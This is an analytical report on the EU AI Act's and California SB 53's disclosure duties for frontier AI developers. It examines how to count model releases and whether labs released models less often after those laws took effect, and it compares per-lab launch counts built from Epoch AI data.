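# Frontier AI model releases before and after transparency laws took effect: how to compare them and what the comparison shows

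## What the two laws require and why they might slow releases

Two laws now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose information about those models. The European Union's AI Act has required this of makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies covered by these laws, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete largely by releasing new models. This report examines whether they released frontier models less often once they had to disclose more.

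A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive general AI models of its time, though each law sets a different cutoff. Release cadence is how often a lab or group of labs releases models, measured in releases per year or days between releases. A transparency law requires developers to publish or report information about their models and safety practices without requiring approval before release. Regulatory drag is how much a law slows releases or development compared with what would have happened without it.

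The last part of that definition makes the question hard, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the law. A lab may release fewer models after a law takes effect for unrelated reasons. It may also release more models than before and still face drag, if it would have released even more without the law.

### The European duties

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mainly by how much computation their training took, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses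 systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of harm to health, safety or society that could spread across the EU market. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this upper tier.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers in both tiers. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining. And they must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Only this summary has to be public, so much of what the lower tier requires is record-keeping. Providers of open-source models are exempt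 from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

The upper tier applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. "Transparency law" is a slightly loose term for this tier, since providers must reduce risks as well as describe them.

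The articles don't specify how much testing or documentation is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that follow the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard, while others must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signing therefore gives providers some certainty about what will be accepted. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. Signatories to the safety chapter commit to writing a report on a model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market, and to giving that report to the AI Office. This report is the EU document most closely tied to a launch date,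 but the lab does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve it.

### SB 53

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an update built on a model already past the threshold is also a frontier model. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The law puts most of the burden on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

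A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and how it manages models it uses only internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

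SB 53 also requires a lab to follow the framework it wrote, which gives the framework more force than an ordinary disclosure. The law sets no minimum amount of testing, but if a lab commits in its framework to certain tests before every deployment and then skips them to launch a week earlier, it has broken the law.

The transparency report is the requirement that applies to every launch. A developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and another whenever it deploys a substantially modified version. Smaller frontier developers need only include a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards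 that labs usually publish at launch, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

Two details give labs some flexibility. Each large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so the company has considerable control over which updates need one. Labs can also begin outside testing before the report exists, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

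After launch, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

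Neither law requires anyone's approval before release. Under SB 53, the state receives documents and reports, but no agency can block a release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. SB 53 contains none of these. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require measures to reduce its risks, or ask a provider to restrict or withdraw it. A lab may well consider those powers before it launches a model.

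### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines for providers appear |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the first version of New York's RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act |
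| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect; large developers must have a disclosure statement on file in Illinois |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's duties to publish a framework and undergo yearly audits begin |

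The European dates agree with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines did not. For a year, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for neglecting those duties. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Models already on the market in August 2025 had a longer grace period. California had no such gap between duties and fines, and the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists the framework, the transparency report and incident reporting among the obligations already in effect.

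New York and Illinois largely copied California. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million and requires nearly the same transparency report, but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and lasts two years unless something material changes. It covers the company rather than each model, so it does not license individual releases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing and adds the independent audit.

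The final texts are the best source for these thresholds, since published summaries can differ from them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as applying only above $100 million in compute costs and as setting its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people. The final version has no cost test and sets the threshold at 50. Neither state's law had taken effect by early December 2026, so until then they could have affected releases only if developers were preparing for them or anticipating them.

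### How a disclosure duty could cost time

If a lab doesn't need permission to release a model, any delay has to come from inside the lab. The most obvious source is the time it takes to write the required report. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report by the day it launches the model, so a model that is otherwise ready has to wait until the report is finished. New York's rule is nearly identical, and the law firm Davis Polk advises legal and compliance staff there to involve product teams early because the documents must accompany new releases.

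Testing could take longer than writing the documents. Developers have to assess risks before they can summarize the assessments, and the EU explicitly requires evaluations for models in its upper tier. Outside evaluators need access to something close to the final model, which may exist only in the last weeks before launch. If a late change makes the model more capable, some tests may need repeating.

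Legal review may also slow releases. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but a sentence in a system card that once carried only reputational risk can now expose a large developer to a penalty, so someone has to check it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction, which adds more drafting.

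Labs may also become cautious about what they would have to publish, which is the hardest effect to see from outside. A lab with an awkward test result might postpone the launch until it has fixed the problem. That delay would be regulatory drag by the definition above, though many supporters of these laws would call it a benefit. A lab might also combine several small updates into one large release to write fewer reports, or describe an update as too minor to need one. Combining updates would lower the number of releases even if development continued at the same speed.

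How much the new duties change release cadence depends on how a lab organises its work. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab releases a model every 60 days and the duties add 5 days to each. If the same people must finish one release before starting the next, the gap grows to 65 days and the lab goes from about 6.1 releases a year to 5.6. The rate ratio, meaning releases per year after a date divided by releases per year before it, is 0.92. If separate teams prepare several models at once, every model still comes out 5 days later than it otherwise would, but only the gap that spans the law's starting date grows to 65 days. Later gaps are 60 days again, so the rate ratio settles at 1. A comparison of cadence will therefore mostly miss this kind of delay, although it can detect the first kind.

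A third possibility is that the paperwork takes staff time but doesn't delay the release, because people write the report while other work is still going on.

The added burden also depends on what labs did before. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers" reported consistently enough. A lab that already published a full system card with each launch only has to add what the law requires beyond that card and do the legal checking. A lab that published little, or published late, has more new work to do. Any slowdown would therefore probably vary across labs, and it may be largest in the first few launches, before labs have templates and routines.

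### What people predicted in 2025

The most direct predictions of a slowdown concerned Europe. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for model developers, went well beyond the AI Act, and would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. Later that month Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said that Google would sign, but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. His concerns included steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. Both companies had an interest in lighter rules, though Google's warning is perhaps more telling because Google still agreed to sign. If a lab launched late in the EU but on time everywhere else, that would bear out either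 prediction, but a worldwide count of releases would not show the delay.

In the United States, the argument was more about the number of laws than about any one of them. President Donald Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face 50 conflicting regimes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Trump argued that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China (AP, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). The argument has some merit, because one transparency report takes little work, but a company that must satisfy many states with different definitions and deadlines has to check each launch against all of them. But it is a weak basis for predicting a slowdown in 2026,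 when only one of the three state frontier laws, California's, was in effect.

Opponents of regulation also complained that the first RAISE Act was vague, and so did Governor Hochul, who signed it in December 2025. Her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company that cannot tell what a law requires may do more than it has to or delay a release. New York responded by moving its text closer to California's SB 53, which suggests that its lawmakers thought SB 53 had largely avoided the problem.

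On the other side, Newsom's signing statement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies", which praises a compromise but makes no definite claim about speed. A better argument is that the requirements would formalise what the leading developers already did, as both the legislature's findings and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September 2025, said. If so, the law should barely slow those developers. Anthropic added that without legal requirements, labs would face growing pressure to cut back their safety disclosures to compete. This complicates the measurement, because if labs had been about to drop their system cards to save time, a law that kept the cards in place would make releases slower than they would have been without it, even though no lab did anything new.

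Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up safety and liability provisions. Companies rarely lobby against rules they do not expect to burden them, so the lobbying is some evidence that the industry feared the earlier drafts. It is much weaker evidence about the law that passed. None of these people or companies estimated the effect in days or number of releases. A delay of a week per launch would therefore let critics say they were right that the law would slow releases, and let supporters say the effect was too small to matter.

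## Choosing the dates and deciding what counts as a release

A before-and-after comparison needs a dividing date and a rule for which models to count. These choices can determine whether the same list of models shows a slowdown or a speed-up.

### Signing, application or enforcement

A law can start to change what a lab does when lawmakers adopt it, when its duties begin to apply, or when authorities can punish a breach. SB 53's duties and penalties both took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and fines became possible only in August 2026.

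The date of application is the obvious default, because until then a lab can legally launch a model without the required documents. But labs know the date in advance and may adapt before it arrives, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose a lab would release six models a year without any law. If it brings one launch forward to beat the deadline, it releases seven in the year before and five in the year after. The rate ratio is 0.71, even though the lab still releases twelve models over the two years. If it instead takes on the new paperwork a year early and slows to five releases in both years, the ratio is 1 and the comparison doesn't show the loss of one release a year.

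Dividing releases at the signing date partly accounts for labs preparing before a law applies. But labs can only prepare for duties they understand, and the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines appeared only weeks before the EU duties applied. An analyst could also leave out the months between signing and application. For SB 53, that would discard the whole autumn of 2025, and there are already few releases to count.

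The rules may also take many months to affect launches if they change how a lab plans and tests a model from the start. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and providers should estimate its training compute before that run starts. When the guidelines came out, labs had probably already finished pre-training the models they launched in August 2025.

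The enforcement date may also be a suitable cutoff, since a duty without fines may change little. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, according to its EU summary of the model's training data (OpenAI, 2026). The summary is marked version 1 and was last updated on 30 July 2026, 231 days later and three days before the Commission could issue fines. GPT-5.5 reached the market on 23 April 2026, and OpenAI last updated version 1 of its summary on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* showed that many providers had published summaries when enforcement began and many still had not. At least for this duty, OpenAI seems to have treated the enforcement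 date as its deadline.

The enforcement date is too recent to be the main dividing line. Only four months separate it from early December 2026, and they cover a single season. The application dates are a better choice for now, and the enforcement date can be used as a second test once a full year of releases has followed it.

Using both application dates creates a problem because they are only five months apart. The EU duties applied for the last 152 days of 2025, so in a comparison of 2025 with 2026, 42% of the "before" year falls after the EU date. SB 53 was in force for seven of the first twelve months under the EU duties, so if releases slowed in the spring of 2026, a count alone could not show which law was responsible. Only August to December 2025 had the EU duties without SB 53, and that period is short and has its own seasonal pattern.

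### Did labs hurry to beat the European deadline?

The AI Act gave labs an unusually clear reason to launch early. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's guidance for providers. Paul, Weiss says they do not have to retrain those models where that would be impossible or a disproportionate burden. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that if a provider cannot recover some facts about an older model's training data, it may leave gaps in the summary as long as it explains them. A model launched on 1 August therefore had two years longer to comply than one launched the next day. If labs expected compliance to be costly, we would expect some launches to have moved from August into July.

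A simple test uses the dated table of models published by the research group Epoch AI. It counts launch days, which are dates on which a lab released at least one counted model. Models that a lab released on the same day count once, and two labs releasing on the same date count as two launch days. Five US labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) had one launch day in the 30 days before the 2 August deadline, when xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. They had three in the 30 days from 2 August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

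Wider counts don't show a rush either. The five labs had five launch days in the 60 days before the deadline and six in the 60 days after it. Adding the Chinese developers in this table and in an older one from Epoch AI brings the 30-day count to four before and four after.

OpenAI launched its flagship model five days after the duties began. Launching a week earlier would have given it a two-year grace period. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI expected the duties to be a small burden, but there are others. Fines didn't start until August 2026, so a lab could miss the deadline for its training summary at little immediate risk, as several apparently did. The model may not have been ready a week earlier, and skipping a week of final testing could harm a lab more than the paperwork would. The grace period also had limited benefit because it would have covered only that model, and a lab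 that releases a successor within months has to comply for the successor anyway.

The launch of gpt-oss is especially weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates the larger gpt-oss model's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold for the systemic-risk tier, so the open-source exemption may cover it. The sample is also only four launches. If each were equally likely to fall before or after the date, they would split three to one or more unevenly in 10 cases out of 16. The test is evidence against the idea that labs dreaded the deadline, but it cannot rule out that they expected a moderate burden.

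Launches didn't bunch up and then stop around the enforcement date either. The five labs had five launch days in the 30 days before 2 August 2026 and three more in the next 12 days, where Epoch's table ends. July was busy. On 17 July the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) marked six new entries in eight days on a chart of the leading models. But launching before 2 August brought no exemption, so labs had less reason to hurry than in 2025.

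### The winter lull

SB 53 took effect at a quiet time of year for model releases. The best evidence is a list in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) of 20 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026. The longest gap, 49 days, runs from 17 December to 4 February, which the study describes as the winter break. The study has a different purpose. It proposes that researchers who use language models to analyse data commit in advance to running their final analysis on the next model released, so that they cannot keep adjusting the prompts until that model gives the result they want. This requires an exact rule for which model is next.

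A short window around 1 January mostly measures this break. By Epoch's dates, the five US labs had two launch days in the 30 days before SB 53 took effect and none in the 30 days after. The count also fell a year earlier, from four to one over the same 30-day windows, when no such law was in force. With 90 days on each side of the date SB 53 took effect, the count is seven before and eight after.

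Whether the 2025–26 lull was longer than usual depends on which models count. Epoch's table shows a gap of 50 days for the five labs, one day more than the study's because Epoch dates Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February. The previous winter's gap was 35 days, from OpenAI's o1 on 17 December 2024 to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 21 January 2025. If small and experimental models are excluded, the next launch after o1 came on 5 February 2025, so that gap was also 50 days, between the same calendar dates as a year later. The 2025–26 lull also extended beyond California's large developers, since Epoch's table has no release from any developer worldwide between 22 December 2025 and 27 January 2026. SB 53 might have delayed a launch by a few days, but the holidays are a good enough explanation for the gap.

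The study's list has three gaps of more than 40 days, and each falls near a legal date. The first begins five days after the EU duties applied, the second begins on the day Newsom signed SB 53, and the third spans the day SB 53 took effect. With this many legal dates to choose from, a long gap is likely to fall near one of them even if the law didn't cause it. The second gap, from 29 September to 13 November, doesn't appear in Epoch's table, which includes OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 7 October and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October.

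Comparing the same months of the year avoids seasonal distortion. For the European date, this requires a full year on each side. For SB 53, the months since January 2026 can be compared with the same months of 2025. The EU duties did not yet apply in the first seven months of 2025, so over those months the SB 53 comparison cannot separate the two laws. This is a limitation, but it distorts the results less than comparing the busy autumn with the holidays would.

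### Four definitions of a release

Another option is to count only the models above the laws' compute thresholds. Outsiders usually can't do this, because labs rarely disclose training compute. The table behind Epoch AI's analysis of how long each model led its rankings leaves the figure blank for most closed models. For GPT-5 it gives 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate "speculative", which Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate to within a factor of 30 either way. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so GPT-5 could exceed both the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 and California's threshold of 10^26, only the EU's, or neither.

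A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The number of models above that threshold would rise even if no lab released models more often. Epoch avoids this problem by defining a frontier model as one among the top ten by training compute when it came out, but that ranking depends on the same uncertain compute estimates.

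The legal unit also differs from the product that a lab announces. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says that the model is not a modification of an earlier one and that the disclosures cover GPT-5.2 and all later releases in its lifecycle. The summary for GPT-5.5 has the same wording. Between those two models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and smaller versions of GPT-5.4, some or all of which may belong to GPT-5.2's lifecycle. *AI View* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that one summary can cover several models or versions if its content would be the same for each. AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol, and could only guess that Luna might be the base model for both. A count of legal models would be the most relevant to regulatory drag, but nobody outside the labs can make one reliably.

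Many analysts count flagship models instead, meaning those a lab presents as its best or most important. This is close to what most people mean by a frontier release, but it takes judgement. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) and *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026) both treat Meta as having released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. However, Epoch's table lists Meta's Muse Spark with a release date of 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scores 152.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines results from many benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores about the same, at 152.2. It is hard to see why only one of them would count.

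Counting every public model needs less judgement but mixes flagships with cheap variants. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, an automated site, lists 32 OpenAI releases in the 180 days to about early November 2026, or roughly 65 a year. SwiftAlerts, which leaves out minor versions, counts five in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's table shows ten OpenAI launch days in the same year. Much of this thirteenfold difference comes from how each source defines a release, although the periods differ too.

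The last option is to count capability records, which are releases that scored higher than every earlier model on a chosen index. A lab cannot inflate this count with version numbers or small variants. But records are rare. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch's data, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some margins are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval around GPT-5 Pro's score is more than three points wide. Rescoring can also change the order. Epoch's older table puts Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, while its newer one puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. The count also leaves out labs in second place, whose releases could be delayed by months without affecting it.

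Launch days for a fixed group of labs are the best main measure because they are frequent enough to compare and anyone can check them against public dates. Records are a useful second measure because they show whether extra launches came with better models. Thomas and colleagues offer a good test for the wording of a counting rule, which is whether a third party could use it to decide if a new release qualifies. Their broader warning also applies, since an analyst who picks the date, window and definition after seeing the counts can usually find the desired result. It is best to fix all three before counting.

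### Borderline cases

Version numbers cause the most trouble, because labs have changed how they use them. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o under the same name in May, August and November 2024, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025. Between August 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, with a new number for each update. Counting only new version numbers will therefore show a speed-up that is partly due to the change in naming. Excluding point versions such as GPT-5.6 would leave OpenAI with only GPT-5 in that series for nearly a year. It is fairer to count both point versions and updates released under an existing name, provided the lab offered each one as a distinct model.

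Models from the same family that launch on the same day count as one release, because they share one set of launch preparations. GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions therefore count once, as do the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. A smaller version that comes out later counts as another launch day, as GPT-5.4 Mini did 12 days after GPT-5.4. This rule is a little arbitrary, since a lab could raise its count by staggering a family's releases over two weeks.

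For previews, the release date is the first day ordinary customers could use the model. The announcement date is too early because SB 53's transparency report is due at deployment. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch's data give a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If a public preview later becomes the finished product without changing, that does not count as a second release.

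Sources disagree most about previews. Epoch dates xAI's Grok 4.20 to 17 February 2026, while Thomas and colleagues, who included only models listed on the model marketplace OpenRouter, date it to 31 March. A six-week difference can move a release across a cutoff date. Here, the later date made Grok 4.20 the first eligible model after Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on 25 March.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, belong in the main count because both laws can apply to them. They should also be labeled, since the EU's open-source exemption might give them a different pattern.

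A restricted release, meaning a launch limited to selected organisations, should be counted only once the model is open to customers generally. The dates of the restricted launch and the general opening are both worth recording, because the gap between them may be a delay that needs explaining. A release date in a dataset does not always mean that customers could use the model. For example, Epoch's table gives Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician a version release date of 8 May 2026 but lists its accessibility as "unreleased".

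### What the published counts show

Several people and websites have published informal counts, made to illustrate a trend or answer a passing question. Segreto, who writes a newsletter, counted 67 flagship releases and checked the dates against the labs' announcements. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, counted models from major labs in Artificial Analysis's catalogue. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-made report, warns that its extraction may contain errors. It takes its yearly totals from a site called the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker and its series of benchmark leaders from another called temperature2.

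| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto, seven labs | Flagship text and reasoning models, with same-day families counted once | Average gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 to mid-July |
| Segreto, OpenAI only | Same rule | 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025, 35 in 2026 |
| Segreto, Anthropic only | Same rule | 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025, 29 in 2026 |
| SwiftAlerts, five labs | Flagships and major versions | Releases in the year to mid-2026: Anthropic 6, OpenAI 5, Google 4, DeepSeek 2, Meta 0 |
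| Keenable, ten labs | Public frontier language models, including open weights | 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025, and 55 in 2026 to the end of July |
| Keenable, benchmark leaders | Models that took the outright lead on one index | Average of five gaps: 147.2 days at the end of 2024, 15.8 at the end of 2025, 28.2 in July 2026 |
| Thomas and colleagues, four labs | General-purpose models, without small or specialised versions | 20 releases from August 2025 to May 2026, on average 15.4 days apart |
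| Tunguz, major labs | Models in one catalogue | About 20 a month since November 2025, with a flat trend |

Some of the disagreement comes from which labs are counted. If three labs each release a model every 60 days, the combined gap between releases is 20 days. If three more labs join at the same pace, it falls to 10 days, although no lab has sped up. Segreto attributes the fall in the combined gap largely to this composition effect. His own figures suggest that it matters less for the recent trend, because the two leading labs sped up about as much as the group did. From 2024 to 2026, the combined gap shrank by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4.0. New entrants still help explain why the combined gap is as short as eight days.

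Segreto found that Google's gap between releases widened in 2026, and SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating while Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not. An industry average hides such differences, including a slowdown at one lab if others make up for it. Reporting separate counts for each lab in a fixed group avoids this problem.

The choice of period also affects the result. Segreto's averages fall sharply from 2025 to 2026, while Tunguz sees no trend in the nine months from November 2025. Both could be right if much of the acceleration had happened by November, though Tunguz also counts many more models. Yearly averages cannot show whether releases changed when the EU duties took effect, because those for 2025 combine the seven months before that date with the five months after.

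Errors in the dates add some noise. DemandSphere, a company that maintains another tracker, corrected six release dates in an April 2026 audit, when it listed about 40 models. Even Epoch changed Grok-3 mini's release date from 9 April to 24 June 2025 between its older and newer tables. Errors of a few days have little effect on a full-year comparison but can change the result of a 30-day one.

The calendar-year figures do line up with SB 53's starting date, but they differ widely. Segreto's count implies a rate ratio of about 1.8 for 2026 against 2025, and the ten-lab tracker, scaled up to a full year, implies about 1.1. In the series of benchmark leaders, the average gap grew from 15.8 to 28.2 days, a rate ratio of about 0.6, which a critic of the law could present as a slowdown at the frontier.

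That slowdown depends on the index. The same calculation with ECI records gives an average gap of 47.8 days at the end of 2025 and 40.6 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the table's latest record in June 2026. On that index, new leaders arrived slightly faster after SB 53 took effect.

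## Counting releases before and after, lab by lab

One list supplies almost all the counts that follow: the dated table of models that Epoch AI publishes with its capability index. Epoch took the data on 1 September 2026, and the newest entry dates from 13 August. For the European date, the rule is:

1. Keep the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), xAI and Meta, and drop the rest.
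2. Use Epoch's release dates, and count each date once per lab, however many models the lab released that day.
3. Keep small models, open-weight models and updates released under an existing name.
4. Compare 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 with 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026. Each period has 365 days.

Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick are an exception and count as one release. Epoch dates Scout to 5 April 2025 and Maverick to 6 April, but they were parts of the same launch.

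Two events in June 2026 could also confuse a count. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), while Epoch dates the release to 9 July. The count uses the later date because the June launch was restricted. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to its *Release notes*. That model also counts once, on 9 June.

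The table lists every launch day in date order and marks open-weight models with an asterisk. Where a lab released several models on one day, the table usually lists only one or two of them.

| Lab | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9: GPT-4o update (6 Aug), o1-preview (12 Sep), GPT-4o update (20 Nov), o1 (17 Dec), o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr), o3-pro (10 Jun) | 11: gpt-oss* (5 Aug), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5 Pro (7 Oct), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.4 Mini (17 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.5 Instant (5 May), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul) |
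| Anthropic | 3: Claude 3.5 Sonnet update and 3.5 Haiku (22 Oct), 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May) | 11: Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Haiku 4.5 (15 Oct), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Sonnet 4.6 (17 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Sonnet 5 (30 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul) |
| Google | 11: Gemini 1.5 updates (24 Sep), 2.0 Flash (11 Dec), 2.0 Flash Thinking (21 Jan), 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemma 3* (12 Mar), 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), 2.5 Flash (17 Apr), 2.5 Pro update (6 May), 2.5 Flash update (20 May), 2.5 Pro update (5 Jun), 2.5 Flash update (17 Jun) | 8: 2.5 Flash update (25 Sep), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3 Flash (17 Dec), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), 3.1 Flash-Lite (3 Mar), Gemma 4* (2 Apr), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul) |
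| xAI | 4: Grok-2 (12 Dec), Grok 3 (9 Apr), Grok-3 mini (24 Jun), Grok 4 (9 Jul) | 4: Grok 4 Fast (19 Sep), Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), Grok 4.3 Beta (17 Apr), Grok 4.5 (8 Jul) |
| Meta | 3: Llama 3.2* (24 Sep), Llama 3.3* (6 Dec), Llama 4* (5 Apr) | 2: Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul) |
| Total | 30 | 36 |

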